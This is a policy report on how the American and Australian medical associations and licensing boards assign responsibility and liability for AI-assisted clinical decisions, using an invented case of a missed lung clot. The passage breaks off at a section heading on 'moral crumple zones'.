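# Doctors' responsibility for AI-assisted medical decisions: the AMA positions and the limits of automation bias as a defence

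## AI in the consulting room and three kinds of responsibility

Most doctors encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine as software that produces something for them to act on, such as a reading of a scan, a draft clinical note or a suggested treatment. If the output is wrong and the doctor follows it, the patient may be harmed. Medical associations and licensing boards in the United States and Australia hold that the treating doctor is still responsible for the decision. Negligence law separately determines whether doctors, hospitals, software developers or insurers must compensate the patient. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, complicates both responsibility and compensation, because doctors expected to catch the software's errors may miss more of them than the rules allow for.

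In this report, "the American AMA" means the American Medical Association, and "the Australian AMA" means the Australian Medical Association, a separate body with its own position statement on AI. Neither licenses doctors. State medical boards do that in the United States, and national boards that work with the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) do it in Australia.

### How many doctors use AI, and for what

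The claim that over 80% of American doctors use AI at work comes from an American Medical Association press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, which gives 81% for 2026, up from 38% in 2023. But in the survey behind it, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% is the share of doctors reporting "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice. That combines the 72% who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no option for not knowing, so the fair comparison is between 38% and 72%, which is slightly less than double.

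Even that comparison is rough. The American AMA lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17 in 2026 and counted partly completed questionnaires for the first time, and all the answers are doctors' own reports. "Use" also covers a lot of ground. A doctor counts as a user on the strength of one listed item, with no minimum frequency, and many of the items are clerical. These are the seven most common, as shares of the doctors who answered:

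| Use in the doctor's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' online messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

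About one American doctor in six reports using AI for diagnosis, the task that worries lawyers most. Most of the remaining growth is in reading and writing. A wrong note can still hurt someone months later, but doctors check a draft differently from a diagnosis.

### What the doctor does with the output

Decision support is software that gives a finding or recommendation, which a clinician then accepts, changes or rejects. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial example, uAI DiscoverPE, on scans from three hospitals in Xinjiang, China. The software analyses a CT scan of the lung arteries, reports whether a clot is present, marks where suspected clots lie and scores how much clot there is. Other decision support works from text, for instance by suggesting treatments that fit a patient's record.

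American regulators treat these two sorts of software differently. Under non-binding guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2026, makers of software that interprets images should expect the agency to regulate it as a medical device, according to the National Law Review. Software that works from ordinary clinical information, offers options and shows its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate probably falls outside the device rules. A doctor may therefore encounter decision-support software that no regulator has examined.

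Some AI tools draft text that the doctor then edits and signs. The most common is the AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note from a recording of the consultation. Others draft replies to patients' messages. According to Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, scribes in Australia usually do not count as medical devices, and the practitioner has to check that the record is accurate. Doctors check the draft against their memory of the conversation, and that memory fades over a busy clinic.

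Triage software screens incoming scans and moves suspected emergencies up the radiologist's worklist. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. In July 2024 the FDA cleared one such tool, Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage, for lung clots. When the software suspects a clot, the doctor gets a pop-up with a small, low-quality preview captioned "not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". The software leaves the scan in the normal queue and moves no scan down it. Doctors who receive an alert must still view the full images.

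The lack of an alert therefore does not mean that a scan is clear. In Aidoc's own test on 499 scans from six American sites, the software flagged 94.39% of the scans that contained a clot and missed about one in eighteen. The design allows for this because a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but it stops being safe if someone elsewhere in the hospital starts to treat the lack of an alert as an all-clear.

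Autonomous AI is a system whose clinical output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. Examples are still few. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering acne prescriptions through a phone app in Utah, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient scans their face and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. From then on, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10%. The product therefore begins as decision support and becomes autonomous at patient 101. Every prescription carries a clinician's name,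 although the software writes it.

A review can continue even when there is permission to drop it. Utah had earlier allowed Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written. Fortune (2026) described a plan in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, then a random 10%. But about three months after the start, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (October 2026) described the same arrangement.

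According to Origo's account of the published figures, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and disagreed with roughly one in eleven. Disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong, and in its own analyses Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy once doctors stop reviewing each case.

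The word "autonomous" has a wider meaning in American billing. The American AMA maintains CPT, the set of codes with which American doctors report their services, and the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* sorts clinical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software draws its own conclusion, at one of three levels:

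- Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must decide whether to implement it.
- Level II software acts unless a doctor cancels the action in time.
- Level III software acts by itself and carries on until a doctor intervenes.

Level I is decision support by the definition above, whatever the billing label. Only at levels II and III can the output reach the patient without anyone looking at the case. The American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reported that the panel in charge of the codes revised these definitions in May 2026, partly because doctors needed clearer guidance on when they had to interpret an output themselves and when it could stand alone.

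### Moral responsibility, professional responsibility and liability

"The doctor is responsible" can mean three different things. Moral responsibility concerns whether the doctor deserves blame, given what they knew and could have done. No institution has to rule on it. Professional responsibility is the duty to answer for one's conduct as a doctor to a licensing board, which can impose anything from a caution to the loss of the licence. Liability is the legal duty to compensate a patient for harm. In a negligence claim, it depends on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances.

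Guidance for doctors often mentions these duties together. For example, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) requires clinicians to meet their "professional and legal obligations" when they use AI. But a doctor can meet one of these duties without meeting another, as the following example shows.

A patient tells her family doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. His AI scribe drafts a note that records no allergies, and he signs it without reading it. Some weeks later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, but the pharmacist knows the patient and stops the order. Nobody was harmed, so there is nothing to compensate and the family doctor is not liable. A licensing board could still ask why he signed a record he had not read.

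Now suppose the pharmacist misses it and the patient nearly dies. The family doctor may well be liable. So may the doctor who owns the practice and employs him, even though she was on holiday at the time, because the common law generally makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work. If she chose the scribe with care and supervised the family doctor properly, she has done nothing blameworthy and a board has no grounds to discipline her, but she may still owe the patient money. A third doctor, retired and no longer licensed, had heard that this scribe dropped allergies and didn't bother to warn his old colleagues. He has no licence for a board to revoke and probably no legal duty to this patient, but most people would still say that he shares the blame.

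The distinction matters when a medical association declares that doctors remain responsible for what they do with AI. Such a statement can express a moral view and influence what boards expect, but it does not decide who pays. The American Medical Association (the American AMA) acknowledged this in its 2024 principles, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, which state that it expects the courts to settle most questions of liability. When it asked doctors in 2026 to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% of respondents putting them first.

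Doctronic has tried to settle part of the question by contract. Fortune reported that the company holds a malpractice insurance policy that covers the AI itself. Such a policy can compensate an injured patient, but there is no equivalent for professional discipline, because software has no medical licence for a board to suspend.

### The missed-clot case

These questions all arise in one example. A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill if untreated, and orders a CT scan of the chest. Decision-support software analyses the scan and returns the reading "no pulmonary embolism". A radiologist is on call but has not yet read the images. The emergency doctor accepts the AI reading and discharges the patient. The reading is wrong. The clot is visible on the scan,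 and it later harms the patient.

The case is invented but plausible. Software that reports a finding as present or absent is already on the market, as the Xinjiang study shows. AI also misses clots that people can see. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in abdominal CT* found that software missed 4 of 50 lung clots that radiologists had already reported, with no apparent cause. Those were abdominal scans that included part of the lungs, so the rate does not apply to dedicated chest scans.

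The doctor also had reason to give the reading some weight. If one in five of the patients scanned had a clot, and the software was as accurate as BriefCase-Triage was in Aidoc's test, only about one in seventy of the scans it passed as clear would contain a clot. In routine scans of cancer patients, where clots are much rarer, the 2026 review *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* puts the chance that a negative AI result is correct above 99.9%. But the same review recommends AI as a second reader or a triage tool and advises against using it alone to detect clots, as the emergency doctor did in the missed-clot case.

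Two facts are left open because the legal answer may depend on them: whether the doctor opened the images, and whether a competent emergency doctor, who is not a radiologist, would have recognised the clot on them. "Visible on the scan" means only that a trained reader who looks at the images can see the clot.

The patient could make a claim against several parties besides the emergency doctor. The radiologist on call could have read the scan before the discharge if someone had asked or the hospital's rules had required it. The hospital bought the software, decided who would see its output, and set the rules on when a radiologist must confirm a reading. The developer trained and tested the software and wrote the description of its limits. Any of these parties may be insured, but an insurer pays only if the policy covers work done with AI. Doctors cannot assume that their insurance covers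 the AI tools they use, and Ahpra advises those who are unsure to ask their insurer.

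## What the two medical associations and the licensing boards say

The emergency doctor who accepted the wrong reading in the missed-clot case could find guidance in two kinds of document. The American and Australian AMAs publish policies setting out the rules each would like governments, courts and hospitals to follow. Licensing boards and the bodies that work with them publish guidance on conduct, and a board can discipline a doctor who neglects the duties behind that guidance. Nearly all of these documents leave the clinical decision with a human, normally a doctor. They differ more on who should be held responsible when the software is at fault.

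### The Australian AMA's statement of 2023

The main text is the Australian Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023), a seven-page position statement. It covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgement, so the same provisions apply to decision support and autonomous AI.

In paragraph 2.8 the association asks for clear lines of accountability that show who is ultimately responsible for a misdiagnosis or mistreatment. It adds that a human should always make the ultimate decision on patient care, but it doesn't say there that whoever makes the decision is also responsible for the error. It comes closer to saying so in paragraph 2.16, which states that the person "ultimately responsible" for clinical decisions, and for communicating with patients, must always be a human, "usually a medical practitioner". That person should also play a meaningful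 part throughout the patient's care.

The scope of "usually" is unclear. It seems to allow a nurse practitioner or a pharmacist to decide within their own field, yet in paragraph 3.1(b) the association wants regulation to ensure that "the medical practitioner" makes the final clinical decision. The association is firmer in paragraph 2.23, where it says that healthcare organisations, governments and insurers must never let someone in a non-clinical role make the final decision with the aid of AI.

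In paragraph 3.4(f), the association says that the final decision on treatment should rest with the patient and the medical professional, but recognises that manufacturers, medical professionals and service providers such as hospitals will sometimes have to share responsibility for the consequences. The emergency doctor could cite the paragraph to argue that the developer and the hospital should bear part of the blame for the missed clot, but the association does not say which cases it has in mind or how large each share should be.

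The association holds doctors "always" ultimately responsible in paragraph 2.16 but accepts in 3.4(f) that others sometimes share the responsibility. These positions are consistent if 2.16 concerns professional responsibility for the decision and 3.4(f) concerns liability for the harm, though the association does not draw that distinction itself. Paragraph 3.10 supports this reading, because there the association asks for regulation that settles who is accountable for errors and ties the request to compensation. It claims that without regulation, compensating misdiagnosed patients "will be impossible to achieve". This is an overstatement, because a patient can already sue in negligence, and the difficulty is proving who was at fault.

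In paragraph 3.9, the association says that regulation should specify points at which a human intervenes, and that the human's final decision must be meaningful, "not merely a tick-box exercise". It refers readers to a Canadian government directive on automated decisions as a model, but offers no test for what is meaningful. An emergency doctor who discharged the patient without opening the images would probably fail any such test, but it is harder to judge one who opened them, could not interpret them and trusted the software. If a regulator tried to settle that case by prescribing how doctors must check an output, it would conflict with paragraph 3.12, where the association says that regulation must not add to the profession's compliance burden.

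The association leaves the decision with doctors and, in return, wants them to have control over the tools. It says that clinicians must be the ones to choose whether to use AI, and that hospitals, insurers and administrators must not impose it (3.11). Practitioners will often judge that a patient needs something other than what the software suggests, and the association says no protocol should undermine their independence when they do (2.23). It also tells all doctors to arrange appropriate indemnity insurance before they use AI in their practice (2.27), which suggests that it expects some of them to face claims.

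In August 2025 the Australian Medical Association released a new report on AI and called for a dedicated group of health experts to advise on regulation. In the media release *AMA calls for expert clinical oversight of the use of AI*, its president, Danielle McMullen, said that accountability must remain with "the clinician or clinical team". She did not repeat the 2023 point about manufacturers and hospitals sharing responsibility. The mention of a team was new, and it is awkward for licensing boards because they discipline individual practitioners. However, a remark in a media release does not amend a position statement, and in July 2026 the web page for the association's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* still showed no revision.

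### The American AMA's policies from 2018 to 2024

The American Medical Association makes policy through its House of Delegates, an assembly of physicians and medical students. The delegates adopted its first policy on AI in 2018, as the association reported in *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* explained that the term reflects its wish for these tools to support physicians' decisions, not make them.

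Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a proposal by one of the association's members, reprints the older policies in full. In the 2018 text, liability is only a subject for the association to explore. A year later the delegates took a side. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage* described the 2019 policy as a clarification and expansion of the first, but on liability it was a new departure. The delegates decided that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and to prevent harm, and they applied the principle to particular cases:

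- If someone requires doctors to use an AI system, and the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk, whoever imposed it must bear all the applicable liability.
- Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for harm that arises directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. They should carry insurance for it and provide for it in their contracts with users.
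- If a non-disclosure agreement hides a system's flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients (a "gag clause"), nobody should pay for the system, and the party that introduced or enforces the clause assumes liability for any harm.

Each of these rules covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the hospital in the missed-clot case had required emergency doctors to discharge every patient whose scan the software passed as clear, the first rule would put the liability on the hospital. If the hospital only required them to run the software and left them free to call the radiologist, the requirement did not stop anyone from reducing the risk, so the rule would not help the emergency doctor.

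The 2019 policy does not define "autonomous" in its rule on autonomous AI. In the American AMA's billing codes, the term includes software that recommends a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject. Under that definition, the developer of the clot software might have to accept liability. If "autonomous" means that no clinician reviews the individual case, the rule does not apply to the developer, because the emergency doctor was supposed to review the case.

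The 2019 delegates also said that nobody should penalise physicians for declining to use AI while standards and evidence were still changing. They opposed any rule by hospitals, insurers or governments that required physicians to use AI in order to be licensed, be paid or participate in a health plan. The Australian AMA agrees with them on this point.

The next revision took longer. The American Medical Association's board approved principles in November 2023, but the delegates who debated them in June 2024 could not agree and postponed the decision until November. Some of the objections concerned disclosure, according to the report the association published with the final text. Commenters feared that a duty to tell patients about AI would burden hospitals, amount to a new form of informed consent and damage patients' trust in their doctors. The House of Delegates adopted the principles on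 12 November 2024.

Principle 1(g) requires decisions influenced by AI to include specified points at which a "qualified human" intervenes. The association defines that person as a licensed physician with the training to provide "the same medical service without the aid of AI". The wording on intervention points is almost the same as the Australian AMA's, but the definition is much stricter. In the missed-clot case, the service was reading a chest CT, so the radiologist on call would qualify, but an emergency doctor who could not have read the scan alone would not. The definition also conflicts with a common reason for buying diagnostic software, which is to let clinicians act on tests they cannot interpret themselves.

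The rest of 1(g) is less strict. The greater the potential for harm, the earlier the physician's judgement should enter the patient's care. "With few exceptions", there "generally should be" a human in the loop who can override the software. The adopted text had "a human" here, which might have allowed a nurse or a technician to serve as the check. The current policy, as Tyroch reprints it, rules that out by requiring "a qualified human". Under principle 2(b), AI may not create records or messages on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review, so the family doctor who signed his scribe's note unread would have broken this principle.

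Section 5 of the principles, on liability, repeats the 2019 rules on mandates, autonomous AI and gag clauses, and adds a protection for individual doctors. Under 5(b), doctors who neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about a technology's quality and safety should not be liable for its performance. Under 5(c), any protections for doctors who use AI should match the association's wider policies on reforming malpractice law.

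In the report that accompanied the principles, however, the association tells physicians that they are "ultimately responsible" for selecting and using AI appropriately, as they are for any other device or diagnostic product. It warns that pleading ignorance of how a system works will probably weaken a doctor's defence in a malpractice case. Choosing a tool with no clinical validation, or using one outside its intended purpose or patient group, could expose the doctor to a claim. Even relying on a tool whose developer has not disclosed how it works will probably increase the doctor's risk.

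Principle 5(b) is compatible with the report's warning that not knowing is dangerous, because it protects only doctors who neither knew of a problem nor had "reason to know" of it. A doctor has no reason to know of a hidden flaw they could not have discovered, but does have reason to know what the product information contains, even if they never opened it. The protection also covers only "the performance of the technology", so doctors remain answerable for their own choice and use of it.

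This matters for the missed clot because an AI system can perform as its developer promised and still miss some clots. If the product information gave the rate of missed clots, the emergency doctor had reason to know that a negative reading might be wrong. Principle 5(b) would protect that doctor against an undisclosed fault, such as a software update that made the readings less accurate. It would offer little protection against the ordinary errors that the developer had disclosed, which human review exists to catch.

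### The American AMA in 2026

By 2026 states were letting companies test AI that acts with little or no review, including in Utah's prescribing projects, and much of the AMA's new policy responds to these tests. In March, Tyroch proposed that the AMA draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. She also wanted model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national association of American licensing boards, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Her text was only a proposal to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice.

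The resolution that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted in June came from Texas. According to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the Texas Medical Association opposed AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, and asked its delegates to take a similar resolution to the national meeting. The House adopted a milder version. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that the AMA will press for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI in diagnosis, prescribing, care management and other functions. Such tools must work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and preserve continuity of care. They must also have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, and comply with regulation, including rules on liability and documentation.

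The American Medical Association's press release *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* described the June policies as establishing that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The June resolution is less absolute, because it sets conditions for autonomous tools, which implies that some will exist. It is also in tension with the 2019 rule that makes the developers of autonomous tools liable. The association's principle assigns liability according to who can prevent the harm, and a doctor who directs the tool has some control over the risk, so a developer could cite the resolution against the doctor.

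At the same meeting, the delegates strongly recommended that physicians be trained before they use AI in the medical record, because AI-generated notes can contain errors that later interfere with care. They also ordered a study of how governments might regulate or license AI that performs clinical functions. The association adopted new policy at its November meeting. Its main point, according to the headline of the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

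Between the two meetings, the association published two frameworks with different emphases. The August 2026 framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, concerns the doctor's role. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports its main claim, that individual tasks will change with technology while the physician's lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and oversight of how medicine uses technology, will stay much the same. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop".

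The October framework allows software a larger role. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that its central principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Oversight can change as the evidence changes. Those who use such a system should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This extends the 2019 principle and does not start by assuming that the treating doctor answers for everything. A doctor who only receives the output of a system that the hospital chose, configured and monitors would, on these criteria, be less accountable than the hospital.

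In November the delegates made their most direct request yet for a change in the law. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, they adopted a policy on 9 November under which the AMA will lobby for legal protection for doctors who don't use an AI tool or who reject its advice. The 2024 report had already raised the possibility that courts might one day find doctors liable for not using AI. The delegates also decided that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, rather than the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

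The 2019 rule covered only developers of autonomous systems, so the new policy extends the association's claim to ordinary decision support. Its effect would depend on what counts as a defect. A product that misses a clot may not be defective if its misses stay within its declared error rate. The protection for doctors who reject the software's advice would not apply to the emergency doctor, who followed it.

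### Where the associations agree and differ

Both associations say a doctor should make the decision. The American AMA also asks, in much more detail, that others be held liable for faults in the tool.

| Question | Australian AMA | American AMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | A human, usually a doctor | With few exceptions, a licensed physician who could do the task without AI |
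| What must the review involve? | A meaningful decision at specified points | Judgement at specified points, earlier where the risk is higher |
| Who answers for choosing and using the tool? | The clinician should have free choice; a human answers for decisions | The physician |
| Who answers for faults in the tool? | Manufacturers, doctors and providers sometimes share responsibility | The developer, if the AI is autonomous; the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, if the product is defective |
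| What if a hospital requires the tool? | Hospitals must not impose AI on clinicians | The hospital bears the liability if its requirement prevented doctors from reducing the risk |
| What if the doctor had no reason to know of a problem? | No specific position | The doctor should not be liable for the tool's performance |
| What if the doctor rejects the AI's advice? | Protocols must protect the doctor's independence | The law should protect the doctor from liability |

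The American AMA's position is more useful to doctors in bargaining than the Australian AMA's, because it specifies who should pay. It also defends doctors' interests more openly. In the 2024 report, the association supported a ban on discrimination by clinical algorithms while "strongly" opposing new liability for the physicians who use them. The Australian AMA concedes more in one respect by listing medical professionals among those who will have to share responsibility.

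### Which rules bind a doctor

A judge does not have to follow any of these policies. The American AMA's 2019 text begins by committing the association to "advocate" for what follows, so it directs the association's lobbying. The Australian AMA describes its statement as a set of considerations and policy parameters, not as guidance on how and where to apply AI. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that the American AMA's October framework likewise sets no requirements for physicians or developers.

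A medical association's policy becomes binding when a legislature, regulator or hospital adopts it. In 2025 the Texas Medical Association backed Senate Bill 815, which now forbids health insurers in Texas and their agents from using AI to make, "wholly or partly", a decision that care is not medically necessary or appropriate. A qualified human must make that decision, and the state's insurance department can audit how insurers use algorithms. Pierce presents the law as a success for the association's lobbying.

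Many other states have legislated since. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group cited by KFF, counted 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026, of which governors had signed 108 by mid-October. The measures cover AI in general, but human oversight in health care was among the most common subjects. Eight states limited insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. At least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. California required health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools.

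Most of these duties fall on someone other than the treating doctor. The insurance laws apply to insurers, and the California law applies to health facilities. A ban on relying solely on AI requires an insurer to involve a person, but it does not by itself ensure that the person reviews the case closely.

One federal rule applies directly to doctors and imposes a liability that the American Medical Association had opposed. According to the association's report, by November 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services had finalised the rule, which requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by clinical algorithms and to reduce the resulting harm.

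### Ahpra's guidance in Australia

For Australian doctors, the duties that a board can enforce come from its code of conduct. In August 2024, Ahpra and the national boards issued guidance on how those codes apply to AI. Gordon, Burrett and Etchegaray's *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners* (2024) notes that the guidance covers every registered health profession. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) describes the principles as a translation of existing obligations, so a practitioner cannot argue that the duty is new or that the profession has yet to settle it.

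Ahpra's central principle is that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and must apply human judgement to any output of AI. Australia's regulator of medicines and devices, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), approves some medical software. Ahpra says that approval "does not change" the practitioner's responsibility to apply oversight and judgement, though a doctor could reasonably take it as a sign that the software is safe to rely on. The Australian AMA wants every AI tool to be assessed against the TGA's requirements before clinical use, but this would not change the doctor's duty under Ahpra's guidance.

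Ahpra says that before using a tool, practitioners should at least review the product information, including how the developer trained the tool, which populations it was tested on, its intended use, and where it should not be used. The user or the organisation should also test the tool to make sure it is fit for purpose. A hospital can do that with a few hundred of its own scans, but a family doctor working alone can hardly test diagnostic software seriously. Ahpra does not explain what testing would be enough.

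Practitioners also have to know their employer's or hospital's governance arrangements for AI and their own role in them. In the missed-clot case, a board could ask whether the emergency doctor knew the hospital's rules about confirming a reading with the radiologist. The board would have to decide whether the doctor had exercised any judgement about the reading before acting on it. It would not need to show that the software was bad, or even that a competent emergency doctor would have seen the clot.

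Under the guidance, doctors should also tell patients about the use of AI, with the level of detail depending on the tool. Ahpra does not expect doctors to give a technical explanation of software that helps interpret images, but it does expect them to obtain informed consent for an AI scribe. It warns that recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime.

### The Federation of State Medical Boards

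The FSMB advises the state medical boards. Its House of Delegates adopted the report *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. The report binds no doctor until a state board acts on it, but it is the best guide to how American boards are likely to think.

The federation starts from the fact that boards license doctors and have no authority over tools, so the doctor is the only party to an AI error whom a board can discipline. It concludes that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harms that occur. Taken literally, that includes harm from a defect no doctor could have found, which would contradict the American AMA's principle 5(b).

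However, the federation says that how far a board holds the physician accountable should depend on the risk the tool creates and how closely its function resembles the practice of medicine. Software that schedules appointments therefore calls for far less scrutiny than software that diagnoses. As software takes over more of the doctor's work, the federation wants boards to examine the doctor more closely, while the American AMA wants liability to move to the developer. A state could do both, because boards judge professional conduct and courts decide liability, but doctors would then face the strictest professional scrutiny when using tools for which the developer pays the damages.

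The federation is more specific than either association about what a doctor must be able to show afterwards. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. That reason should generally be that following the software would not have met the standard of care. Once the tool has produced a result, the doctor may not ignore it, and the record must show how the doctor used it.

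Doctors therefore need a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, but the federation asks slightly more of those who disagree. It explicitly tells them to write their rationale down, while it tells those who agree to have one ready. It also defines acceptable disagreement rather narrowly. Doctors often choose between two treatments that both meet the standard of care, and one who prefers a different treatment from the software's could struggle to say that the software's would have been negligent. This makes agreement easier in a busy clinic. The law that the American AMA began to seek in November 2026 would remove liability for declining AI advice, but a board could still ask for the written reason.

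To meet this requirement, the emergency doctor in the missed-clot case would need a rationale beyond "The software found no clot", which only repeats the recommendation. A low clinical suspicion, a normal blood test or a call to the radiologist could provide one. The federation treats a failure to apply human judgement to *any* AI output as a violation of professional duty, so the doctor could face discipline even if the scan had turned out to be clear.

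Some software is too complex for anyone to trace how it reached a result. The federation does not want boards to forbid these "black box" tools, because patients may benefit from them. It expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the software arrived at its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. Only the second expectation seems realistic for image analysis. A doctor can explain why a negative reading fitted the patient's symptoms, but even the people who built the software could only guess how it missed a particular clot.

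The report also covers record-keeping. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions by state boards from 2015 to 2019, before AI scribes were common. Physicians still have a duty to review records that AI has created, and will probably be accountable if an inaccurate one harms a patient. The federation says hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools should teach physicians about them, give physicians access to performance reports and review the tools regularly. It also wants developers to build software that boards can audit, so that a board can judge whether a doctor who relied on an output departed from the standard of care. But these are requests, since a medical board cannot discipline a developer.

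In 2026 the federation announced a workgroup to address cases that its earlier approach fits badly. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. It will look at companies that sell AI care directly to patients, AI inside hospital record systems, and state schemes that relax the rules for trials, such as Utah's. KFF reports that the group met in Washington in early October. In November the federation and the American AMA published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The forum's subjects included liability and the modernisation of oversight, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026),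 a repost of the announcement.

The workgroup faces a problem that the 2024 report only touched on. A rule that physicians must apply judgement to every output works only if a physician sees every output. Under Utah's acne-prescribing scheme, most patients will eventually receive a prescription that no doctor has looked at individually. A board could ask the supervising clinician about the monthly sample, but not for the reasons behind a particular prescription. In 2024 the federation advised state boards to examine how their laws define the practice of medicine, so that they could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

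## Arguments for and against keeping responsibility with the treating doctor

The associations and licensing boards give few reasons for holding the treating doctor responsible, but four arguments could support their position. They are that the doctor controls the decision, that the doctor knows the patient, that the patient needs someone who must answer for the decision, and that being responsible gives the doctor an incentive to check the AI's output. These arguments support different kinds of responsibility. An argument that justifies a board in questioning the emergency doctor about the missed clot may not justify making that doctor pay for the harm. None of the four rules out holding others responsible as well.

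### Control

1. Someone who makes a decision, and could have decided otherwise, is responsible for it.
2. The treating doctor makes the final decision and can refuse the software's advice.
3. Therefore, the treating doctor is responsible for a decision that follows the software's advice.

The second premise can be true in principle but false in a busy emergency department. Doctors who cannot see how the software reached its reading are free to reject it, but they have no good way to tell when they should. Lack of time also makes rejecting it harder. *Not someone, but something* (2025) asks whether clinicians will always feel able to override AI advice, or whether time pressure and workflow will make deference "the path of least resistance". In its 2024 report, the American Medical Association noted that employed physicians may feel they have no choice about using AI, because the hospital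 requires it or because the hospital's record system includes it as standard.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) replies that uncertainty is endemic to medicine. Doctors often do not know exactly what causes a patient's symptoms or whether the patient will respond to a drug, and this has never made it especially hard to say who is responsible for the treatment. On this view, opaque software gives the doctor one more uncertainty to weigh before relying on it.

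The reply works better against opacity than against haste or compulsion. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if trials show how often it helps and harms, and the same could be true of software with a published error rate. But when a drug fails, the patient often comes back no better and the doctor can try something else, whereas the patient with the missed clot had already gone home. A published error rate is also of little use to a doctor who has no time to act on it or whose hospital forbids the alternative.

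Still, a doctor can have control over a decision without understanding the software or even being able to read the scan. The emergency doctor could have phoned the radiologist. If that call was feasible, the doctor had real control over the discharge, though not over how the scan was read.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

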